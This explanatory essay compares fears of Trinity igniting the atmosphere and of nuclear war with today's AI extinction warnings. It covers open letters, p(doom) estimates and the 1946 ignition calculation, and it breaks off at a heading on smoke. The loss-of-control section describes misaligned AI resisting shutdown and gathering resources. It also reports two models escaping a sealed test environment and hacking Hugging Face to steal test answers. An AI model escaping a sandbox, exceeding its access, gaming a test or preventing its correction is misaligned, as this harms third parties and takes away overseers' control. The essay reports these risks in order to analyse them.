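# Nuclear-age fears of apocalypse and today's AI extinction warnings compared

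## Two nuclear fears and today's AI extinction warnings

People who warn that artificial intelligence (AI) could cause human extinction often compare the risk to nuclear weapons, and so do people who think the warnings are wrong. They draw on three episodes: the worry that the first atomic test might set the atmosphere on fire, the fear that nuclear war would end civilisation, and the decades of deterrence and arms control that followed. They disagree partly because they have different episodes in mind.

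### Fission, fusion and the Trinity test

Fission is the splitting of a heavy atomic nucleus. When a neutron strikes a nucleus of uranium-235 or plutonium-239, the nucleus can break into two lighter ones, releasing energy and two or three more neutrons. Those neutrons can split further nuclei, in what physicists call a chain reaction. If each fission causes, on average, more than one further fission, the reaction grows by itself, and in a bomb it ends in about a millionth of a second.

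Fusion joins light nuclei into a heavier one, which also releases energy. Nuclei carry a positive charge and repel each other, so they fuse readily only at temperatures of many millions of degrees. Fusion powers the Sun. A hydrogen bomb uses a fission explosion to reach the temperature fusion needs.

The Manhattan Project, the wartime American programme that built the atomic bomb, detonated its first device in the New Mexico desert on 16 July 1945, in a test code-named Trinity. The plutonium fission device released more energy than 20,000 tons of TNT. Within four weeks the United States had dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

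### A fear of accident and a fear of war

Well before the test, some of the project's physicists had asked whether a fission explosion could start fusion in the air. Nitrogen makes up about 78% of the atmosphere. If the bomb heated nitrogen nuclei enough to fuse, and their fusion heated the neighbouring air enough to fuse more nitrogen, the burning could spread around the planet, an event called atmospheric ignition. The physicists calculated that this would not happen, and it did not happen when the bomb was tested.

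The fear of nuclear war grew later, as countries built more weapons. In this scenario, people would destroy the world by choice or by blundering into a war nobody wanted. Cities would burn, and the soot might cool the planet and ruin harvests, an effect called nuclear winter. Researchers disagree about how severe this would be, and a war could end civilisation without killing everyone.

Whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere depended on the physics of nitrogen, which nobody's choices could change. Physicists could work towards the answer on paper, and the Trinity test then confirmed it for a bomb of that size. The danger of nuclear war depends on what governments, officers and warning systems do, and it recurs every year. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945, which is somewhat reassuring, but a year without nuclear war does not rule out one in the next. Someone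 who says that people once expected the bomb to end the world, and it didn't, could mean either fear, but the reasons we survived are different in each case.

Both fears have rough counterparts in AI. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, as summarised by the Center for American Progress, separates misuse, where people deliberately use AI to cause harm, from malfunctions, where AI systems behave in harmful ways their makers did not expect. It also includes a third group, systemic risks. A malfunction resembles ignition because the builders would cause a disaster nobody wanted, while misuse is closer to war. The match is loose, since competition between companies or states could also make a malfunction more likely.

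### The warnings about AI

The best-known warning is the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, which the non-profit released on 30 May 2023. It calls for "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" to be "a global priority" and names pandemics and nuclear war as risks of the same order. More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed it by the day of release, according to *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023). They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Some came from the nuclear field, including Angela Kane, a former UN High Representative for Disarmament Affairs, and Alan Robock, a climate scientist who studies nuclear winter.

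The nuclear comparison was deliberate. In the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), its director, Dan Hendrycks, said that people working on AI needed to have the conversations that nuclear scientists had before the bomb existed. He added that the world had successfully cooperated to reduce the risk of nuclear war and should put the same effort into reducing the risk from AI. The statement itself contains no probability, mechanism or policy. That made it easy to sign, but it also means readers can infer little from the signatures beyond a shared view that the risk deserves serious attention.

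Later appeals made specific demands. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute, another non-profit, published a letter calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. More than 50,000 people signed the letter, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter.

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which employees of the leading AI companies published on 28 July, makes a more modest demand. The signatories write that companies may be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. They ask the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" that could let the world "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Nolan (2026) pointed out in *More than 1,200 AI workers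 across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that they do not ask any company to slow down now.

A copy of the signatory list saved on the first evening has 1,134 entries, 267 of them anonymous, with 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*). By 2 August the total was 1,324 (Willison, 2026, *Open letters about AI development*). An early estimate based on LinkedIn headcounts, reproduced in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (thezvi), suggests that only about 10% of Anthropic's staff, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's had signed. Senior people were much better represented, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

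OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the request as companies. OpenAI wrote that AI might at some point accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it, and Anthropic cited its own research on AI systems that help build their successors. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had helped shape the request's wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

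The *Pacing the Frontier* statement does not use the word "extinction". Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about superintelligence, complained that the signatories were playing down the danger. He compared them to engineers who praise a bridge's effect on commuting while experts argue over whether it will fall. thezvi thought the vagueness was justified because it let people sign without endorsing a particular view of the risk. For the same reason, readers can't assume that the 1,324 signatories expect AI to kill everyone.

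### Superintelligence and loss of control

Neither statement explains how AI would kill people. The usual account depends on superintelligence, which is AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all intellectual work, and on loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system.

Developers train an AI model until it behaves as they want on the cases they can check, but it may still have learned aims that differ from theirs, a problem known as misalignment. A system with almost any long-term aim will do better if it keeps running, gains more computing power and avoids interference, so it may pursue those things as intermediate goals. Hinton worries about this step in particular. He thinks AI systems "may derive subgoals" that make them want to be rid of people, even with no malicious user involved (Ma, 2026, *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*).

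Operators can notice the problem, switch the system off and retrain it while it is less capable than they are. A superintelligent system might foresee the attempt and prevent it. Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems take over the work of designing their successors, could shorten the time available for noticing. Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI and joined its board in September 2026, expects that people would "permanently lose control" of a superintelligence built without more robust alignment. "If that happens then most people could die," he wrote, in a post quoted in Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). The death of most people would still fall short of extinction.

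An incident that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 shows part of this sequence. Without being asked to, two of its models broke out of a sealed test environment, reached the internet and hacked into the AI company Hugging Face to steal the answers to a test they were taking. People regained control when Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion on its own and OpenAI then deactivated the unreleased model involved, as Nolan reported. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that more capable but equally misaligned AI agents could have done catastrophic damage. This extrapolation depends on capabilities growing faster than developers learn to correct such behaviour.

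### What the p(doom) figures measure

AI researchers often express their worry as a "p(doom)", a personal estimate of the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. The term became widely known in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him and gave his own estimate. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* lists several others, and Fortune quoted Hinton giving his.

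| Person | Estimate | What the estimate covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety researcher | 99.99% | "Doom", not further defined | Axios |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | 25% | Things going "really, really badly" | Axios |
| Elon Musk | about 20% | "Doom", not further defined | Axios |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10–20% | AI systems taking over | Fortune |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | over 10% | Human extinction within ten years | Axios |
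| Yann LeCun, AMI Labs | no figure | "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust" | Axios |

The rows measure different things. Some people count only extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a lasting loss of human control. Only Hubinger's figure comes with a deadline. Sources can also differ on what one person's estimate covers. Hinton told an interviewer of a 10–20% chance that AI takes over, while Axios gives the same range as his estimate for extinction, which would exclude a takeover that left people alive.

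Hinton puts little weight on the precise value. He told CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities "is really just making a wild guess". *"AI教父"辛顿* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that in a BBC interview in September 2026 he called 10% not unreasonable and 1% foolish, but insisted that nobody knows how to calculate the figure.

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, has objected that Hinton's figure is not based on science or research. Hinton replied that he was not making a prediction. According to 凤凰网's *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026), he compared the number to telling someone that a car has a 10% chance of overturning, which is enough to keep them from getting in. Hinton therefore means the number as a warning, but this does not answer Huang's objection, because a warning about a car is persuasive only if there is some reason to believe the 10%.

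Treating p(doom) as a fixed quantity raises a further difficulty. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the risk depends on how developers build AI and how societies govern it, and so rejects the picture of AI development as a roll of dice with set odds. On that view, a p(doom) is partly a forecast of human conduct, as an estimate of the chance of nuclear war would be, whereas an estimate of the chance of atmospheric ignition was not.

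### How an argument from analogy works

Most uses of nuclear history in this debate are arguments from analogy, and they have a common form:

1. A known case had certain features and a certain outcome.
2. A new case has the same features.
3. Those features produced the outcome in the known case.
4. So the new case will probably have the same outcome.

These arguments tend to fail at the third step, which people usually leave unstated. The conclusion does not follow if something other than the shared features produced the outcome, no matter how many features the two cases share.

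Experts feared that the Trinity test would destroy the world, and it did not, but this does not show that experts' fears about AI will also come to nothing. The two cases are alike in that experts were afraid, but the air did not burn because of the physics of hot nitrogen, which would have been the same had nobody worried. One could still argue that experts' fears of catastrophe are usually mistaken, but that would require a long record of such fears, in which Trinity would be a single entry.

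Hendrycks's appeal to nuclear cooperation needs the same check. If governments managed to limit nuclear weapons because inspectors could count missiles and track uranium, the precedent helps with AI only to the extent that inspectors can count or track something similar in AI development.

Sometimes an analogy rests on the right feature, but it is unclear whether the new case has that feature. Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher who signed *Pacing the Frontier*, likened AI that improves AI to a runaway nuclear chain reaction. A chain reaction runs away when each fission causes more than one further fission. AI research would do something similar if each improvement made the next one sufficiently easier, and whether that happens has to be measured.

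People who have thought about the comparison draw at least five different conclusions from it:

- AI developers should calculate the risk of catastrophe before they build superintelligence, as the Manhattan Project's physicists did before Trinity.
- Experts have predicted the end of the world before and been wrong, so the public should discount their warnings about AI.
- Governments limited nuclear weapons through treaties and inspections, and they can limit dangerous AI in a similar way.
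- A state can protect itself from a rival's AI by threatening to retaliate or by staying ahead, much as the nuclear powers did with their weapons.
- AI is software with uses across the whole economy and is too unlike a bomb for nuclear history to be a good guide.

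## Could the first bomb have ignited the atmosphere?

The first bomb could not have ignited the atmosphere. No matter how hot a bomb makes the air, the air loses energy faster than nitrogen fusion can replace it, and physicists later proved that this holds for bombs far larger than anyone has built. People still argue about how sure the Manhattan Project's scientists were of this when they ran the Trinity test. The answer affects how good a model the episode is for AI companies. Some researchers want those companies to do a similar calculation before they build superintelligence.

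### Teller's question

In the summer of 1942, J. Robert Oppenheimer, who later directed the Los Alamos laboratory, worked with a small group of theoretical physicists in Berkeley, California, on how an atomic bomb would behave. One of them, Edward Teller, was already thinking about a more powerful weapon, in which a fission explosion would ignite deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. According to the magazine Nautilus, this idea raised the worry that the same explosion might ignite the air.

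Hans Bethe, an authority on fusion in stars who went on to head the theoretical division at Los Alamos, was also at Berkeley. Horgan's *Oppenheimer, Bethe and the Doomsday Hypothesis* gives a transcript of his 1991 interview with Bethe, who remembered Teller coming into the office one day with the question. Teller suggested that two nitrogen nuclei might collide and turn into oxygen and carbon, releasing a lot of energy. Oppenheimer thought it a terrible possibility and went to tell his superior, Arthur Compton, who ran the project's Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago.

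Oppenheimer took the train to see Compton. Wiescher and Langanke (2024) write in *Manhattan Project astrophysics* that Compton collected him at the station and drove him to a holiday home on Otsego Lake in Michigan, where they discussed whether the bomb could ignite the atmosphere. According to Compton's memoir, they concluded that they needed further experiments to confirm that it would not start a runaway reaction in the air. Bethe had meanwhile studied the problem and found it extremely unlikely that two nitrogen nuclei would get close enough to react.

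German leaders heard of a similar fear. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes the memoir of Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, who asked the physicist Werner Heisenberg whether scientists could keep nuclear fission under control with absolute certainty. Heisenberg gave no final answer, and Hitler was "plainly not delighted". Speer's question was about fission continuing indefinitely, not about nitrogen. Germany had mostly given up on a bomb by 1942, largely for logistical reasons.

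At Los Alamos, Teller gave the nitrogen problem to Emil Konopinski, who was skilled at calculation. The two apparently wrote a report on it in 1943, but only references to that report have been found. *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*, the full treatment that survives, is dated 14 August 1946, thirteen months after Trinity. Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote it as Los Alamos report LA-602, which remained secret until 1979.

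### The calculation

Fusion can spread through the air only if each newly heated region gains energy from fusion faster than it loses energy. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller calculated both rates over a range of temperatures and called the ratio of loss to gain the safety factor. If the factor is above 1, the region cools and the reaction dies out.

Nobody had measured some of the quantities they needed, so they made a policy of "exaggerating the dangers at any point which appears at all questionable".

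The physicists began with the reaction they considered most dangerous, the fusion of two nitrogen nuclei. Oxygen and argon nuclei are more stable and would yield comparatively little energy. In the most worrying outcome, the two nitrogen nuclei form magnesium and an alpha particle (a helium nucleus) and release 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV). Chemical burning releases only about one electronvolt per atom. Many nitrogen collisions would yield less than 17.7 MeV, but the physicists assumed that every one released the full amount.

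They also checked hydrogen, because a bomb set off over the sea might throw up clouds of steam. They found that collisions between hydrogen and nitrogen could not add significantly to the total.

The next quantity was how often nitrogen nuclei fuse. Physicists express this as a cross section, the effective size of the target that one nucleus presents to another, usually measured in barns (10⁻²⁴ square centimetres). Konopinski, Marvin and Teller used about 2 barns, roughly the physical size of the colliding nuclei, in effect assuming that nuclei fuse every time they touch. Experiments with other particles striking nitrogen suggested that this was far too high. For neutrons, the cross section had peaked at about an eighth of a barn.

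At low energies, nitrogen nuclei repel each other too strongly to touch, so they can fuse only by quantum tunnelling, in which a particle occasionally gets through a barrier it lacks the energy to climb. The physicist George Gamow had worked out how sharply the odds of tunnelling fall as the energy drops. *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs* (1946) does the calculation once with Gamow's formula and once with the cross section fixed at 2 barns at every energy, as if the repulsion did not matter.

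The rate at which fusion supplies energy, per nitrogen nucleus, is then

*G* = ½ × *N* × ⟨*σv*⟩ × 17.7 MeV

Here *N* is the number of nitrogen nuclei in a cubic centimetre of air, about 4 × 10¹⁹, *σ* is the cross section, and *v* is the relative speed of two nuclei. The angle brackets mean an average over all the speeds that occur at a given temperature. The formula includes the ½ because each fusion involves two nuclei.

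Hot air loses energy mainly through its electrons. At these temperatures the electrons have come loose from their atoms, and collisions with the nuclei heat them. When an electron swerves past a nucleus, it gives off X-rays called bremsstrahlung, or braking radiation. Air is transparent to these X-rays, so they carry their energy away. The electrons settle at a temperature where they radiate energy as fast as the nuclei supply it, and this balance sets the rate of loss.

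At the lower end of the temperature range, the air loses energy thousands of times faster than fusion supplies it. The margin narrows as the temperature climbs, because faster nuclei fuse more often. At 10 MeV (about 116 billion degrees), the formula gives a gain of roughly 1.3 million MeV per second for each nucleus. The safety factor reaches its lowest value, about 1.6, just above that temperature. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller called this decline in the safety factor the "only disquieting feature" of their result.

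The actual safety margin is wider than 1.6, because that ratio comes from deliberately exaggerated inputs and applies at more than 100 billion degrees. According to Wiescher and Langanke, a bomb heats the atmosphere to only a few million degrees.

### How large a bomb it would take

Reaching 10 MeV at a single point would not be enough, because the alpha particles that carry most of the fusion energy are fast and would escape a small hot region before heating it. The 1946 paper puts the distance these particles travel at 57 metres, so it considers what it would take to heat a sphere of air with that radius.

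| Quantity | Approximate value |
|---|---|
| Nuclei in a sphere of air 57 metres in radius | 4 × 10³¹ |
| Average energy of each nucleus at a temperature of 10 MeV | 15 MeV |
| Energy needed to heat the nuclei | 6 × 10³² MeV |
| Energy from 1 kg of fissile material, burned completely | 5 × 10²⁶ MeV |
| Fissile material needed | 1.2 million kg |

The sphere also contains some 3 × 10³² electrons, and heating them increases the energy needed. The figure of a million-odd kilograms assumes that every nucleus in the bomb splits and that all the energy heats the air. The authors judged that in practice at most 1% of the energy would do so, which raises the requirement above 100 million kilograms. The Trinity explosion released about as much energy as the complete fission of a little over one kilogram.

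If the nitrogen turned into oxygen and carbon instead, as Teller had first suggested, the sphere could be much smaller. Those fragments carry more electric charge than alpha particles and stop sooner, within about 7 metres. This shrinks the volume of air to be heated by a factor of more than 500, but the reaction releases less energy, so the safety factor is higher.

Teller was more interested in hydrogen bombs, which the authors thought might increase the danger. Burning deuterium radiates less of its energy away inside the bomb, so more might be left to heat the air. They estimated that such a bomb would need a volume of over 1,000 cubic metres to ignite the atmosphere, equal to a cube ten metres on each side.

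Even that would not be enough, because of Compton scattering, the effect for which Compton had won a Nobel Prize. When an X-ray hits a very hot electron, it tends to gain energy. X-rays escape a small hot region before this happens, but in a large one they collide with electrons on the way out and carry off the extra energy, so the losses grow with the burning region. The authors expected this to put out the reaction within a few hundred metres.

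Wiescher and Langanke read the report's abstract as leaving open the possibility that more powerful bombs could ignite the atmosphere. But they leave out the sentence after the passage they quote. Inside Science includes that sentence, in which the authors argue that even with bombs of the required size, Compton scattering would "make a chain reaction in air impossible".

The authors were less confident in the closing paragraphs. They had treated the burning as a simple advancing front, and they conceded a distant chance that "some other less simple mode of burning" could sustain itself. They added that even if the reaction died within a few hundred metres, the ground shock and radioactive contamination might still cause a worldwide catastrophe. They concluded that it was unreasonable to expect the nitrogen reaction to spread, but that the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental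 basis, which "makes further work on the subject highly desirable".

Some of that work was done in the early 1950s, when Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee built an accelerator to measure how readily nitrogen and oxygen nuclei fuse. Alexander Zucker, one of the young physicists who took the measurements, recalled that nobody told them directly what the measurements were for. According to Wiescher and Langanke, the results showed that nitrogen fuses less readily than the 1946 paper had assumed.

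### What the physicists knew before Trinity

None of these measurements existed in July 1945. Physicists already knew by then that ignition was impossible, according to Inside Science, which relies on a 1991 interview with Bethe. Wiescher and Langanke write instead that Bethe's estimates indicated the bomb would not get hot enough, but that nobody could call ignition impossible without data on the fusion rate.

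The best contemporary evidence is a letter that Teller wrote to Enrico Fermi, another of the project's leading physicists, on 31 October 1945. Answering likely questions about the hydrogen bomb, Teller wrote that there was "not the remotest possibility" that it would ignite the air. He thought the risk had been greater at Trinity, when their conclusions rested on "longer extrapolations from known facts". Teller wanted to build the hydrogen bomb, so he had a reason to make the earlier test look riskier. But he was writing to a colleague who knew the work and could have contradicted him.

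Without the 1943 report, it is impossible to check how much of the 1946 argument the physicists had worked out before the test. They probably had the core of it, because the limit on the fusion rate can be calculated from the size of a nitrogen nucleus alone, and the shortfall in the bomb's energy is simple arithmetic. This is uncertain, though, because they were still asking for more work a year after the test.

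The question also kept coming up after the physicists had lost interest in it. AI Impacts' *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world* quotes one scientist's complaint that it "somehow got into a document that went to Washington". Every so often, someone there would notice it and send the question back to the physicists.

### "Three in a million"

According to a much-repeated story, the physicists estimated the chance of destroying the world at three in a million and went ahead. The story comes from the novelist Pearl Buck, who described a conversation with Compton in *The American Weekly* in 1959, fourteen years after the test.

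Buck's text, which Inside Science quotes, contains two separate claims. The first is a threshold: Compton told her that he would not have proceeded if the chance of vaporising the earth had come out at more than about three in a million. The second, in Buck's own words, is that "Calculation proved the figures slightly less", which would be an estimate. People who cite the number usually mean the estimate, though Buck attributes only the threshold to Compton.

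The estimate is hard to believe. The surviving calculation yields a ratio of two rates, and no step produces a probability. One could get a probability by guessing how likely the physicists were to have made a mistake, but such a guess is unlikely to fall just under a limit of three in a million. Buck also attributes to Compton the claim that hydrogen nuclei are "unstable". They are not, and a Nobel laureate in physics is unlikely to have said so in that form. According to Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Bethe thought that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton.

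The threshold is more plausible. AI Impacts accepts it, partly because Compton never disputed the article, although he lived for another three years and was still giving lectures in the month before he died. His silence is weak evidence, since busy people often let errors in magazines pass. But Buck also quotes him as saying it would have been better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk "drawing the final curtain on mankind", and somebody who believed that might well have set himself a limit. AI Impacts calculates that, with 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, a limit of three in a million would have meant accepting about 7,000 expected deaths, not counting future generations.

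In 1976, Bethe wrote that "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible." He had been more cautious just after the war. Time quoted him telling the Senate's Atomic Energy Committee that igniting the air or the sea seemed "extremely unlikely", and in an article for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Bethe (1946) called the public's concern "very well taken". By 1982, Nautilus reports, he was saying "I didn't believe it from the first minute" and adding that he would not have bothered to go to Michigan in Oppenheimer's place. He told Horgan in 1991 that the idea was "absolute nonsense".

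His language hardened over thirty years, perhaps because the evidence had improved and perhaps because he was tired of the question. But his point in 1976 is compatible with Compton's threshold. Nitrogen either can sustain a fusion reaction or cannot, but a physicist in 1942 who did not know which could still ask how likely he was to be wrong, and Compton's threshold makes sense as a limit on that probability.

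### Fermi's bets and Conant's fright

On the evening before the test, Fermi offered to take bets on whether the bomb would ignite the atmosphere and, if so, whether it would burn only New Mexico or the whole world. People laughed, some nervously, and a few accepted the bet. Scientific American describes Fermi as mocking Teller's old concern, and that seems right, since nobody could have collected on a bet that the world would end. Writers have nevertheless used the story as proof that the scientists were gambling with the planet.

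The physicists held a more serious pool on how powerful the explosion would be. Guesses ran from zero (a dud) to the equivalent of 45,000 tons of TNT. Isidor Rabi, who arrived late and had to take the last number left, won with 18,000; the actual figure was about 22,000. The designers' uncertainty was about the bomb's yield. Bethe said he never thought of ignition at the test. He worried about the initiator, the part that starts the chain reaction, because he had helped design it and its failure would have meant a fizzle.

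James Conant, a chemist and one of the project's overseers, was less calm. He had expected a quick flash, but the light filled the sky and seemed to last for seconds. He wrote that his "instantaneous reaction" was that "something had gone wrong" and that the atmosphere had caught fire, which people had joked about minutes earlier. Conant's fright is weak evidence about the physics, which was not his field, but it suggests that the theorists' confidence had not fully reached the people supervising them.

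### Later doubts

The idea was public soon after the war. Bethe's article of March 1946 opens by mentioning "much public discussion" of whether atomic bombs could start a chain reaction in the atmosphere. Inside Science, however, credits Buck's 1959 article with bringing the idea to the public eye, and AI Impacts writes that the public knew nothing of the risk until many years after the Manhattan Project. The earlier worry among the project's own leaders did stay secret, as did the detailed calculation that answered it.

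Bethe was writing before Operation Crossroads, a series of tests, including an underwater explosion, that the US Navy was planning for the summer of 1946. Water is denser than air and full of hydrogen, so the question of ignition arose again, this time about the sea. Percy Bridgman, a Harvard physicist who won the Nobel Prize later that year for his work on high pressures, wrote to Bethe about it. He admitted that he knew little nuclear physics, but he objected that nobody, however brilliant, could foresee everything that might happen so far beyond what physicists had tried before. He thought the case for running even the slightest risk of so vast a catastrophe looked very weak to an outsider.

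Bridgman feared that the public would one day learn that scientists had relied on flimsy evidence, and that the backlash would destroy the freedom of science. He did not really expect the sea to explode. Los Alamos forwarded his letter to General Leslie Groves, head of the Manhattan Project, on 13 March 1946. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller finished their report five months later. The letter may have prompted the report, but no document establishes the connection.

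Wiescher and Langanke write that the fear persisted throughout the nuclear testing programme, as bomb yields grew from thousands of tons of TNT to millions. If so, the weapons designers' experience should have eased it. They found it very hard to ignite deuterium, whose nuclei repel each other far less than nitrogen nuclei do, and eventually needed a two-stage design to make the fuel hot and dense enough. Nothing heats and compresses the open air in that way. In 1961 the Soviet Union exploded the largest bomb ever, the 50-megaton Tsar Bomba (a megaton is a million tons of TNT), above an Arctic archipelago, and the air did not ignite.

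The dispute resumed in November 1975, when Horace Dudley, a professor of radiation physics in Illinois, published "The ultimate catastrophe" in the *Bulletin*. He warned of an accidental chain reaction that would consume the nitrogen in the air and the hydrogen in the oceans, then melt the planet to its core. In support, he cited Buck's figure of three in a million as though it were the physicists' own estimate.

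Bethe replied that ignition was simply impossible. He said he shared Dudley's opposition to nuclear war, but that there were enough good reasons to oppose it without adding a false one. Roger Batzel, who directed the weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, told the government in a classified letter that "extremely conservative calculations" had ruled out a fusion reaction in air or sea, even for bombs with unrealistically high yields. Dudley conceded some points but suggested that ordinary hydrogen in the ocean might still burn. The *Bulletin*'s editor answered that this would take conditions like those inside the Sun. He joked that another reply from Bethe might set off a chain reaction he could not contain, and closed the correspondence.

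Dudley had also asked for someone to redo the calculations on a modern computer, and his request seems to have had an effect. In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, two physicists at Livermore, published a paper in *Physical Review A* on the conditions under which a nuclear detonation could travel through a planet's atmosphere or ocean. They proved that neither Earth's atmosphere nor its oceans can sustain such a detonation "under any circumstances".

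Weaver and Wood also calculated how different the Earth would have to be for a nuclear explosion to ignite its oceans. The oceans would need about twenty times as much deuterium, or one atom for every 300 of hydrogen instead of one for every 6,000. Even then, igniting them would take an explosion of 20 million megatons, equivalent to 400,000 Tsar Bombas.

### The calculation that failed

Eight years after the nitrogen report, American weapons designers made a serious mistake in a related calculation. On 1 March 1954 they tested a hydrogen bomb, code-named Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. They expected about 6 megatons and got 15, and the fallout caused an international incident. In *Which Future?*, Nielsen (2026) compares the two cases.

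The bomb's fuel contained two forms of lithium. When lithium-6 absorbs a neutron, it splits and produces tritium, a heavy form of hydrogen that fuses readily with deuterium. The designers were counting on that reaction, and they expected lithium-7 to stay inert. But the fast neutrons in the explosion split the lithium-7 too, which produced much more tritium than they had planned for and therefore more fusion.

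Nielsen, a physicist who once worked at Los Alamos, is glad that "it was the lithium-7 reaction they got wrong" rather than the nitrogen one. That is a fair warning against trusting clever people's calculations. Bravo's yield was two and a half times the prediction. If Konopinski, Marvin and Teller had underestimated the rate of nitrogen fusion by the same factor, their lowest safety factor would have dropped from 1.6 to about 0.6, and fusion would have outpaced the X-ray losses they had counted.

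But Bravo's designers were estimating the most likely yield, and they left out reactions they knew too little about. The 1946 paper calculated an upper limit, so it included the doubtful reaction at the greatest strength its authors thought possible. An error like the one over lithium-7 would have required nitrogen nuclei to fuse more often than they touch, which is impossible.

A limit of this kind can still fail if the authors overlook something, which was Bridgman's worry. According to Wiescher and Langanke, they did overlook one reaction. Neutrons from nuclear explosions turn nitrogen in the air into carbon-14, a radioactive form of carbon, and by the 1960s nuclear tests had roughly doubled its concentration in the atmosphere. The reaction releases little energy and uses up the neutron, so it did not make ignition more likely, but the omission was harmless only by luck.

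The chance of disaster therefore has two parts:

*P*(disaster) = *P*(sound) × *P*(disaster if sound) + *P*(flawed) × *P*(disaster if flawed)

"Sound" and "flawed" refer to the calculation. A proof of safety reduces the first part, the risk if the calculation is sound, to zero, but it doesn't change the second part, the risk if the calculation is flawed. For the nitrogen calculation, the second part was small because a single mistake would not have made the bomb dangerous to the atmosphere. Even if the calculation had been wrong about the X-ray losses, the bomb would still have fallen short of heating the air by a factor of about a hundred million. The prediction for Bravo had no such margin, so one wrong assumption about lithium-7 was enough to make it wrong.

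## How bad a nuclear war would be

A large nuclear war could kill billions of people and end civilisation across much of the world, but the evidence does not show that it would kill everyone. Most of the deaths would come from hunger. Estimates of the death toll depend on how much soot from burning cities would reach the upper atmosphere, which nobody has been able to measure. The physicists who studied atmospheric ignition found that the air would not burn even if every uncertain quantity took its most dangerous value. For nuclear war, the most dangerous values lead to catastrophe, while the mildest plausible ones lead to very little cooling.

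### Blast, fire and fallout

A nuclear explosion gives off a flash of heat that can start fires kilometres away, then a shock wave that flattens buildings and starts more fires. These effects destroy cities, but most people who live far from the targets survive them. In 2022 a team led from Rutgers University modelled a war in which 4,400 warheads, each equal to 100,000 tons of TNT, hit urban areas. The researchers estimated that the explosions would kill 360 million people, about 5% of the population of the countries they covered.

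In 1945 people feared destruction of this kind. That August, the philosopher Bertrand Russell wrote that an atomic war would wipe out the large cities and leave small farming communities living as in the Dark Ages. Torres (2023), in *A Fireball in the Marshall Islands*, argues that almost nobody connected the atomic bomb with human extinction until 1954. That slightly overstates the case, since atmospheric ignition was already under discussion in 1946, but it fits what people expected from a war.

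The fear of extinction came from fallout, the radioactive debris that explosions throw into the air. At Los Alamos, Reines (1947) estimated in *Radioactive Pollution of the Earth's Atmosphere* how many Nagasaki-type bombs would give everyone on Earth a lethal dose, which he took to be about 500 roentgens (a unit of radiation exposure). He assumed that winds would mix the debris evenly around the planet.

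Reines's estimate of how many bombs it would take to kill everybody depended on where the radioactive debris ended up. Its gamma rays travel only about 300 metres before the air absorbs or deflects them, so debris many kilometres up does little harm on the ground. In the cases he considered realistic, it would take about three bombs per person. If the debris settled evenly on the ground, his figures imply that roughly half a million bombs would be enough. He thought the calculation was probably accurate only to within a factor of 20.

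Nobody could have built half a million Nagasaki-sized bombs in 1947, but fewer than 700 hydrogen bombs the size of Castle Bravo would match their combined yield of about 10,000 megatons. The hydrogen bombs would produce less fallout, because part of their energy comes from fusion. Even so, Bravo's fallout covered some 7,000 square miles of the Pacific and fatally poisoned a Japanese fisherman, and scientists found traces in Australia, India, the United States and Europe. In December 1954, Russell told a BBC audience of millions that a war with hydrogen bombs would probably put an end to the human race.

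Later estimates were much less bleak. In August 1983, the weapons laboratory at Livermore finished an internal study of a 5,300-megaton war between the United States and the Soviet Union. *LLNL Study of the Global-Scale Physical Effects of a Nuclear Exchange* (Tarter, MacCracken and colleagues, 1983) estimated an average dose of about 20 rem across the northern mid-latitudes. For gamma rays, a rem is close to a roentgen, so this is about one twenty-fifth of the dose Reines called lethal. Much of the debris would land near the explosions, and the rest would lose most of its radioactivity before coming down.

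Doses in some places would be much higher than the average. Rain could create hot spots of 200 rem, and fallout close to the targets could kill anyone without shelter. Attacks on nuclear power plants in the United States, Europe and the Soviet Union might add 200 to 300 rem worldwide, mostly from long-lived material. The study also projected that the explosions would destroy about a third of the Northern Hemisphere's ozone, which would take several years to recover. On these figures, fallout could kill a great many people but would not make the whole planet uninhabitable.

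### How smoke could cool the planet

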